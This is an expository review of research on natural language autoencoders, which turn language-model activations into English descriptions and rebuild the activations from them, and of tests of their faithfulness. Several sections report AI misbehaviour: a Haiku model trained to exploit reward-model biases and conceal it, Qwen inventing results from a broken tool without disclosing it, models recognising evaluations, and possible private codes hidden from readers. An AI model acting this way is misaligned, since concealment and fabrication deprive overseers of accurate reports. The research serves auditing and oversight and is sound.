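Lin and Chanin (2026) call the training "mostly unsupervised" in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post announcing a public demonstration of the method. The exception is the warm start, the stage with the example summaries. The team cuts text snippets off at random points and records the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, then receives the same text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

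One snippet describes the arrest of officials in Korea in 1519 and breaks off partway through a title, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude lists the formal style of a historical chronicle, the cabinet meeting the text is about to describe, and the need to complete the word "Joseon". These are reasonable guesses about what the target's activation contains.

The warm start usually reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reconstruction training, which no longer needs the summaries, then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 in an NLA for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

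The reconstructor also improves during training, so FVE could rise even if the descriptions became no more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions separately, on five tasks in which a grader uses them to predict something already known about the text or the model's behavior. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they tried, though some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so it had already reached most of its final accuracy after the warm start.

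The two networks could also have passed the added information in a private code hidden in the English. To test this, the team shuffled the passages of each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes would have broken a code based on exact wording or order. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE considerably, but this also removes real information.

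Another possible shortcut is to copy out the text that produced the activation, which would make reconstruction easy. The verbalizer sometimes quotes the text, but it can't quote all of it, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer passages.

The warm start has a lasting influence on the descriptions, which keep the short paragraphs and bold headings of Claude's summaries and still cover the sort of thing Claude was asked to list. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports on a Qwen2.5-7B NLA whose starting summaries were entirely implausible. After reconstruction training, this NLA rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as NLAs with a normal start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

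The warm start determines which dictionary the verbalizer uses, since reconstruction alone can't, as with the weather station. Reconstruction training then adds detail within that dictionary. This works well if Claude's guesses are close to what the activations contain. If the guesses consistently leave something out, the verbalizer may never learn to include it.

The copies also provide grounding that earlier methods lacked. The verbalizer's later layers can already turn the target's activations into words, because they did this in the target. In vec2vec and GeoWarP, a program had to find the connection between two unrelated models, but the verbalizer has a connection to the target from the start. That connection only works for activations that appear at their usual layer, so an untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word.

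### Chalnev's independent version

Chalnev independently arrived at a similar design and published early results in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. The method translates activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Claude. In the warm start, the verbalizer trained on about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations or predicting the surrounding text. Reconstruction training then ran for 4,000 steps, with four descriptions per activation and a penalty for departing from the original model's language.

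The descriptions were specific enough to identify their activations. Among 1,000 activations, the right one was closest to the reconstruction 95.7% of the time. Chalnev points out that this mainly confirms the loop works. In one word problem, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the description of the activation at "She" is about Sarah giving away marbles.

Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations (linear probes) did better than the descriptions on all six properties tested. For example, probes identified the sentiment of a film review 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a language model that had only the descriptions. On sums with two-digit answers, the description never contained the correct answer, although a probe could read the answer's first digit from the activation every time. Chalnev concludes that someone who already knows what to look for should train a probe.

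### Readers trained on known answers

Other ways of reading activations use more supervision or produce less expressive output. The simplest, the logit lens, treats an activation from an earlier layer as if it were the model's final vector, which gives a probability for every possible next token. It needs almost no extra training, but its output is a list of tokens. The list might include "rabbit" while a model is writing a poem, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the model is planning a rhyme or has just read about a rabbit.

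*LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a language model to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations where researchers know part of what the activations should contain. For instance, if a user has asked for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, the researchers know what the assistant is about to discuss, so they can pair an activation from the conversation with a question and a correct answer.

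Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach to more varied training data, such as classification tasks and the prediction of nearby text. They call the resulting models activation oracles. In *Activation Oracles*, they report that these models could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a target, even though the oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data.)

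These readers can answer specific questions, which an NLA can't. But researchers can only train these readers on activations whose contents are partly known, and the question can suggest an answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* finds that the readers' answers are often too vague to check and that the readers invent details when pressed. Some apparent successes come from text inversion, in which the reader works out the nearby text from the activation and paraphrases it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training data designed to prevent text inversion.

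Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA-trained model is a better starting point for an activation oracle. Verbalizers fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions did better than an ordinary copy of Claude Opus 4.6 fine-tuned the same way. However, more reconstruction training didn't consistently help, and the version from just after the warm start sometimes scored higher. Training a model to reproduce the text before an activation often worked about as well and took less compute. An NLA's main advantage is therefore that it can describe something nobody thought to ask about.

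### Editing a description to change a rhyme

If a description correctly states what an activation does, editing the description and changing the activation to match should change the model's output accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentions rabbits, which suggests the model plans the rhyme before it starts the line.

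The team rewrote this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one reconstruction from the other. If the difference is Δ, they replaced the model's activation h at the line break with

h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. With α of at least 0.5, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

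The experiment tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. It shows that the reconstructor turns a change of wording into a direction with a matching effect on the model. A human-written description might have produced much the same direction. The effect could also be a general push towards the word "mouse", without any change to a plan.

Another result suggests that the layer matters. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA worked on a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes.

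A second edit avoids the problem of promoting a particular word. A user asks for a random odd number, but the instructions contain a line of code that rewards even numbers. Opus 4.6 then almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. In five descriptions, the team changed phrases such as "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized", averaged the resulting directions, and added the average at one token in the code. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind, and it always answered with a number.

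Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, in which the model responds to the added direction as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised, because the direction contains the content of the edit. The experiment shows that the activation influences the answer, but the activation could represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain numbers instead of a belief. The experiment is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the code changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour didn't appear in the publicly available version of the model.

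### From strange replies to faulty training data

The most convincing case began with an unexplained fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation with a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint. The model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

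The team examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply well before it appeared and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not mentioning foreign languages at random.

The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreigner writing in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples contained a message translated into English, paired with a reply left in its original language. These examples could teach a model to look for small signs of the user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

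The training examples are independent of the NLA, so they are much better evidence than the description's plausibility. They don't prove that each statement about the user was accurate, and one success doesn't show how often researchers would follow such guesses and find nothing. But the researchers knew where to look because of the description, and it's hard to think of a question they could have asked an activation oracle beforehand that would have helped in the same way.

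In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The team checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature inside a model contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, and it later outweighed a feature for "ends in 92".

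The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the calculator's result. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. They could tell the difference because they read descriptions at several positions, whereas a single description that mentioned deception could have suggested a plan.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

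A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. They first gave it documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases of these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal this.

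An auditor, itself a language model, had to find the motive behind the odd behavior. To succeed, its report had to show that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list strange habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for examining activations.

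One of those other tools was a sparse autoencoder, which expresses an activation as a sum of a few patterns from a learned list. In earlier research, auditors had won with this tool only if its training data included the invented documents. In the new test, both the sparse autoencoder and the NLA learned from general text. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, through features such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not what connected them. The NLA sometimes described a habit as a known reward-model bias, or even named the Oxford study.

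However, the knowledge may not have come entirely from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its settings already contained information about the study. It could have recognised a sign of chocolate recipes in the activation and added the study from memory. An auditor can still use the result, since the goal is to find out what the model knows.

The result has other limits. The output of NLAs for a later layer included individual biases but not the general idea of exploiting reward models, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer would have missed it. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found. When auditors could search only the collection containing the invented documents, they often found the study almost immediately, and an NLA did not help further. The team also changed an existing grading rubric to give credit for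 evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old version undervalued it. This change is reasonable for the task, but it favours the tool that produces such evidence most easily.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Companies test how models behave in staged situations, but the results may be misleading if a model can tell that it is being tested. Sometimes a model writes that it is being tested. To look for cases where it doesn't, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activations. A grader flagged a response if at least one description indicated that the model recognised a test. On 186 descriptions, the grader agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time.

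On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were flagged. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Two of 50 responses from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool were flagged, both from conversations about designing evaluations.

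Ordinary use is an important control because one wrongly flagged description is enough to flag a response that has 50 of them. If one description in a thousand were wrongly flagged, and mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would be wrongly flagged (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). For such mistakes alone to produce the 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified, about six descriptions per thousand would have to be wrongly flagged.

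Nobody can observe directly whether the model recognises a test, so the team made changes that should affect this recognition:

- They added a direction to the activations that represents being in a test. Flagged responses became more common on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting the direction made them less common.
- They rewrote the prompts for eleven evaluations to look more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The rate fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several of the differences could have been due to chance.

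These results show that the descriptions depend on something that differs between tests and normal use. Šekrst and Geld argue that this could be the artificial style of a prompt or the format of a benchmark, and that the model need not believe it is being tested. A description that identifies a prompt as a SWE-bench problem is particularly hard to interpret, because recognising the format is almost the same as recognising the test.

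Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against treating the percentages as probabilities, because they depend on the choice of 50 tokens. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, fewer responses were flagged using the NLA than using the model's own words, because the relevant passage was a small part of a long response and the random sample often missed it. They suggest comparing rates between evaluations or versions of a prompt instead.

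The NLA for Opus 4.6 writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for better ways to choose which tokens to describe. They described all 4.7 million tokens in a large set of conversations and marked the descriptions that mentioned the threat an auditor was looking for. A simple program that used only a token's place in the conversation usually picked better positions than methods that used measurements of the model's computation. On three of four datasets, describing the best 5% of positions found the threat almost as often as describing all of them.

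### Word analogies

Training uses activations that the target actually computed, so it doesn't show how the verbalizer treats other vectors. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this in October with a classic exercise from research on word vectors. If Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq, then

h(Greece) − h(Athens) + h(Baghdad)

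should be close to the activation for "Iraq". They built about 30,000 such combinations, which also covered currencies, family relations and grammar, and gave them to the published verbalizers for four open models.

At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the fourth word. They almost never named the subtracted word (Athens in the example), although it is closely related to a word that had been added. The verbalizer therefore responds to whether each term was added or subtracted, as well as to the subject.

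It could still have reached "Iraq" by recognising Baghdad and naming a related word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked this in two ways. They looked at descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words, and these named the target even more often, 91% to 95% of the time. They also looked at analogies where descriptions of the third word's activation alone never named the target. In these cases, 77% to 82% of the descriptions of the combined vector still named it.

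This is good evidence that the verbalizer has learned a systematic relationship between directions and words. It is less informative about longer texts, because the test used isolated words in a fixed prompt. The results were weaker at the tokens after the word, and at one of these positions the descriptions almost never named any of the four words.

### Fine-tuned descendants

Companies and researchers often fine-tune the same model many times, and training a new NLA for each version would be expensive. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore applied the four original NLAs to fine-tuned versions. For each original model, they used 20 versions trained to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it.

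They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 is as large as the typical spread among the original model's activations on neutral prompts. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE, for prompts that ask for the secret word and for neutral ones:

| Original model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Shift, neutral prompts | FVE change, secret-word prompts | FVE change, neutral prompts |
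|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

For the three smaller models, the old NLA worked about as well as before or slightly better. It did much worse on Llama when prompts asked for the secret word, although it had started from a higher FVE there. Larger shifts don't fully explain this, since Llama's NLA also lost more accuracy for a shift of the same size. Heavier training of the model can make its old NLA useless. The original Qwen NLA could no longer reconstruct activations from Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

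Torrielli and colleagues used Taboo models for a particularly clear test of whether a description depends on the activation. They gave identical prompts to three versions of each original model, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The prompts contained none of these words. The unchanged verbalizer named a version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The text and the verbalizer were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the activations and can't be explained by the verbalizer guessing the surrounding text.

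Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most versions. It often worked best at tokens before the user's message, so researchers could find the word without a special prompt and before the model had written anything. However, the descriptions mentioned "book" for nearly all versions, whether or not it was the secret word, so correct matches on "book" meant little.

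The method did less well with a broader change in behavior. One version of Qwen2.5-7B had learned to give bad medical advice, another to give risky financial advice, and a third to encourage dangerous sports. An auditor had to work out what each had learned, and a grader scored the auditor's reports from 1 to 5. The reports averaged 2.67 with descriptions from the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with a method that combines simpler tools and requires no training. They averaged 1.80 when the auditor could only talk to the models.

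The layout inherited from the warm start was part of the problem. Descriptions usually began with a text's genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The auditor mistook the repeated remarks about format for the main finding.

Further training could make the verbalizer better at describing differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added a reward for naming the correct word in analogies and in six Taboo models, then tested the verbalizer on seven other Taboo models. The share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. This reward requires known answers, so it brings back some of the supervision that reconstruction training avoided.

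## Tests of whether the English is true of the activation

An NLA's reconstruction score measures how well the activation can be reconstructed from a description. A description can score well and still contain false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. In the rhyming experiment, for example, a description quoted an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt.

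Anyone with the prompt can catch this mistake, but researchers build NLAs mainly to learn things nobody can look up, such as whether the model was planning a rhyme or suspected it was being tested. They have therefore studied the claims they can check to find out how much to trust the others.

### False details on the right theme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims about the text, then judged how specific each claim was and whether the text supported it. The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a famous set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention.

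The team described the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several of these positions. They therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and give little weight to any single detail.

They also deleted claims one at a time and ran the reconstructor on the rest. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. A false detail can evidently help the reconstructor if it carries some correct information, as when a description names the wrong king but the dynasty is right.

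Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, audited the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One test gave a language model only the description and asked about the original text's topic, sentiment, grammar and similar properties. Another gave it the description and the original text and asked which of the description's claims the text supported.

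| Model | Correct answers about the text (%) | Unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | Share of the description they occupy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The descriptions were therefore informative even though most of their claims lacked support. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The audit also counts claims as unsupported when nothing in the text contradicts them, so some may be reasonable guesses.

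Studies disagree on whether training makes confabulation worse. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's NLAs for Claude. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and tracked an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. The index rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Its inclusion of writing defects may explain part of the disagreement, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the writing got worse.

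The NLA descriptions became more informative during the same training, even as they became less truthful. Lek and colleagues compared pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A reader answered a question about one text using either that text's description or the other's. At the start of training, the reader typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability with the right description as with the wrong one. After a few hundred training steps, the ratio was between three and eleven.

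### Why the score cannot detect a consistent swap

In October 2026, Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand a description correctly. The proof extends the weather station example, in which "rain" and "snow" are swapped, to everything an NLA can write.

Let V(h) be the description that the verbalizer writes for an activation h, and let R be the reconstructor. Let s be a rule that replaces every possible text and never gives two texts the same replacement, so a reverse rule s⁻¹ can always recover the original. For example, s could swap "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur.

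Now build a second NLA from the first:

1. The new verbalizer writes the old description and applies the swap: V′(h) = s(V(h)).
2. The new reconstructor undoes the swap before doing its usual work: R′(y) = R(s⁻¹(y)).

For every activation, the second NLA produces the reconstruction

R′(V′(h)) = R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

This is exactly what the first NLA produces, so the two have the same average error, the same FVE, and the same value on any other score that compares activations with their reconstructions. But if the first NLA correctly describes a question as being about trademarks, the second describes it as being about copyright.

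A reader who takes the new descriptions at face value does exactly as well as one who has the old descriptions and misreads each of them according to s. How much a reader learns therefore depends on whether the NLA uses words as the reader does, and reconstruction can't measure that. If s assigns replacements at random, the new descriptions are as useless to the reader as random text.

The proof doesn't show that training produces such NLAs, and the warm start and the penalty for departing from it make many swaps unlikely. However, the penalty would be small for a swap between two words to which the early verbalizer gives about equal probability. Anthropic's checks for hidden codes could also miss such a swap, because a description that consistently refers to copyright still does so after paraphrasing or translation into French.

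Real NLAs can also reconstruct activations well while producing false text. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner started an NLA from implausible summaries. According to Denamganaï, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal start. A language model judged 21% of the normal NLA's claims plausible after the warm start, but only 7.6% at the end of training. For the NLA started from implausible summaries, the share rose from 0.08% to 0.7%.

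### Which claims the reconstruction uses

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested descriptions from Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. The unchanged descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims. Other cutoffs gave figures between 1.6% and 4.2%.

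The true share is probably higher, because the method is insensitive. In a related check, the activations did encode a topic, but the method detected it only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing a description hardly changed the score, while masking its content words lowered it drastically, so reconstruction seems to depend mainly on the general subject.

Many details may be missing from the activation or hard to extract from it. Dingeto's linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as the general meaning. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific descriptions may therefore guess these details, and the reward does little to discourage this.

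Dingeto also built small artificial worlds in which every text fills in a fixed template, so the right description is always known. NLAs trained there did develop private codes in all five standard runs, with the reconstructor relying on certain words even though they were false. In one run, the verbalizer supplied a detail that the text gives only after the point where Dingeto recorded the activation. The activation couldn't contain that detail, so the word must have signaled something else.

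A second reconstructor, trained without seeing this verbalizer's output, helped distinguish coded claims from true ones. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. These were toy models, and it isn't clear whether large NLAs behave the same way.

### Identifying a conversation without describing it correctly

Denamganaï's guessing game tests what readers can learn from the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen NLA described one activation near the end of each of 96 conversations, and the Gemma NLA did the same for 93. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, covering its topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then edited each account into up to eight false ones by changing one or two claims. For instance, an adventure about shifting between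 realities might become one about time travel.

The judge, another language model, read the NLA's description and picked the account that best fitted it. Its score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, so random guessing gives 0.5. But the accounts themselves can contain clues. If eight versions share a phrase and differ in one place, a judge may guess which is the original. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with a description of another conversation. This gives a floor, and the gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right description covers:

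gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The table gives the results for Qwen. In half the tests, Denamganaï paraphrased the true account so that it no longer shared wording with the false ones.

| What the judge read | True account | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA description | original wording | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| NLA description | paraphrased | 0.591 | 0.533 | 12.5% |
| Transcript | original wording | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
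| Transcript | paraphrased | 0.965 | 0.575 | 91.8% |

Gemma's descriptions gave gains of 26% and 25%, which is about twice as large but only a quarter of the judge's gain from the transcript.

The same judge did much better when the false accounts came from other conversations, scoring 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions against a floor of about 0.5. The descriptions therefore identify a conversation fairly well but give little help in telling which of several similar accounts of it is true. This is consistent with how NLAs are trained, since a description is rewarded when the activation can be reconstructed from it, not for ruling out false accounts of the same conversation.

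Šekrst and Geld make the same distinction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a philosophical argument rather than an experiment. A passport number identifies one person without describing them, and a sentence can likewise identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. They contrast NLAs with an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This test could have refuted the explanation if it had been wrong. In an NLA, by contrast, the reconstructor that checks the description was trained together with the verbalizer that wrote it.

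The verbalizer may not be losing the missing details, because a single activation near the end of a conversation may not hold much about what happened earlier. Even a general-purpose linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17% on the original wording and 5% on the paraphrases. The comparison also favored the transcript, because Denamganaï had used a model that read the transcript to filter out doubtful accounts. An auditor would also normally read descriptions at many positions, not one.

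Private codes don't explain the poor results either. Denamganaï used reconstructors as readers, checking which account they placed closest to the description in activation space. Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's on Qwen's descriptions. It beat Qwen's by 12 points on Gemma's descriptions, but only with the original wording. The Gemma pair may therefore have some private conventions, but both NLAs failed to separate true accounts from similar false ones.

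Other tools did no better. The judge's gain was 19% when it read Gemma's activations through an activation oracle given only the request "Describe this text.", and at most 7% with the logit lens. This comparison puts the oracle at a disadvantage, because its developers trained it to answer specific questions.

### A hint that the descriptions leave out

A description of the transcript adds little for an auditor who already has it. NLAs matter most for facts about the model's processing that no transcript contains, and Denamganaï tested a case of this kind. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to one option. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, a piece of grading code, or a message about unauthorised access to the answers.

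Suppose a model picks B without a hint, but picks D when the hint is that a professor favours D. The hint caused that answer. In a matching control, the professor favours B and the model picks B, as it would have done without the hint. In both transcripts the model gives the answer the professor favours, so the judge had to use the description of the activation just before the answer to decide whether the hint had made a difference.

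Someone who knows the right answers can do well on this test without any information about the model, because hints that change an answer always point to a wrong option, while those in the controls usually point to the right one. For Qwen's answers to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, calling every wrong hint influential would score 0.82. Denamganaï therefore also calculated results for subsets in which every hint was wrong.

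Readers of the descriptions gained at most 8% on any subset. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and that an answer was due. Yet a linear probe on the same activations could distinguish the two cases. It scored 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where chance is again 0.5. On MMLU questions that Qwen got wrong without help, where the shortcut is useless, the probe scored 0.84.

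Here the activation contained the information and the verbalizer left it out. This failure is more serious than the previous one, although it concerns one position in one kind of task, and the hint might appear in descriptions of other tokens. It also means an auditor can't infer much from what a description omits. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who believes NLAs reveal a model's thoughts could treat the absence of a suspicious statement as proof of innocence.

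### Attributes the model does not report

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give evidence in favour of NLAs in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Mossing also worked on the original method. The paper uses three kinds of fact that a model encodes but doesn't state: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Inferring these facts should help a model predict text, but chatbots rarely need to mention them.

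Qwen3-8B was asked for each attribute in 32 wordings. It received either the text itself or only NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions. The verbalizer received only activations, so its descriptions must have included information from them that Qwen did not use when given the text.

This is consistent with the near-perfect results with transcripts. The text contains all the information about its author that the activations do, but a given reader may not be able to use it. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions would help a stronger reader less. The result is also about broad attributes, which affect the wording throughout a text, whereas the false accounts in Denamganaï's test differed in single details.

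Bazzani and Mossing also looked for signs that a model internally represents its fabrications as fabricated. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without disclosing it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The detector that flagged such descriptions was triggered by only about 1% of descriptions of honest passages. This is direct evidence that a description can reveal a fabrication that the model's output does not disclose, although the detection rate varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

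A benchmark by Blank and colleagues, which Denamganaï discusses, also produced mixed results. To complete a sentence with the symbol of element 26, for example, a model has to get from the number to iron and then to "Fe". NLA descriptions often included such unwritten steps. But nearly every description also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted, and a language model given only the prompt could often guess the steps too.

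Bazzani and Mossing also designed a hint test. They gave Qwen 30 questions with a black square next to the right option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. If Qwen answered the last question wrongly, a judge used the description of the activation at the last square to decide whether the square had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and better NLA designs didn't help. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï's probe results count against this as a general explanation, though the models and tests differed.

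With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. This information may contribute less to reconstruction than other things the verbalizer could write in the same space.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues found a further limitation in the reconstruction reward and designed an NLA without it. The usual reconstructor has to commit to a single activation, although many activations may fit the same description. Let H be one of these, μ their average and u the reconstructor's guess. Both H and u have length 1, so

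‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 H·u

The average error over all the activations that fit is 2 − 2 μ·u. Its minimum is 2 − 2‖μ‖, reached when u points in the same direction as μ. The best possible score therefore depends only on the average of the fitting activations, so information that leaves this average unchanged does not improve the verbalizer's score.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average of the four directions is zero, so the best possible error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left still average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for narrowing the possibilities.

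In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor estimates the activation from a noisy copy and the description. Suppose an activation can point right, up, left or down. This one points right, to (1, 0), and its noisy copy, an equal mix of signal and noise, is at (0.7, 0.7). From the noisy copy alone, right and up are equally likely, and left and down are improbable. The best estimate is then (0.38, 0.38), with a squared error of 0.53. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which moves the best estimate to (0.76, 0) and reduces the error to 0.06.

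The program does this at many noise levels and rewards descriptions that give low error at all of them. In effect, the reconstructor learns the range of activations compatible with a text, as image generators learn the range of pictures compatible with a caption. The reward approximates how probable the true activation is within that range. In the example, "horizontal" doubles this probability, so its reward is about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than that of an empty description.

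The table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained in the usual way. The behaviour score measures how well a reader can predict whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Model and method | Correct answers about the text (%) | Behaviour score (%) | Unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
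| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, usual | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
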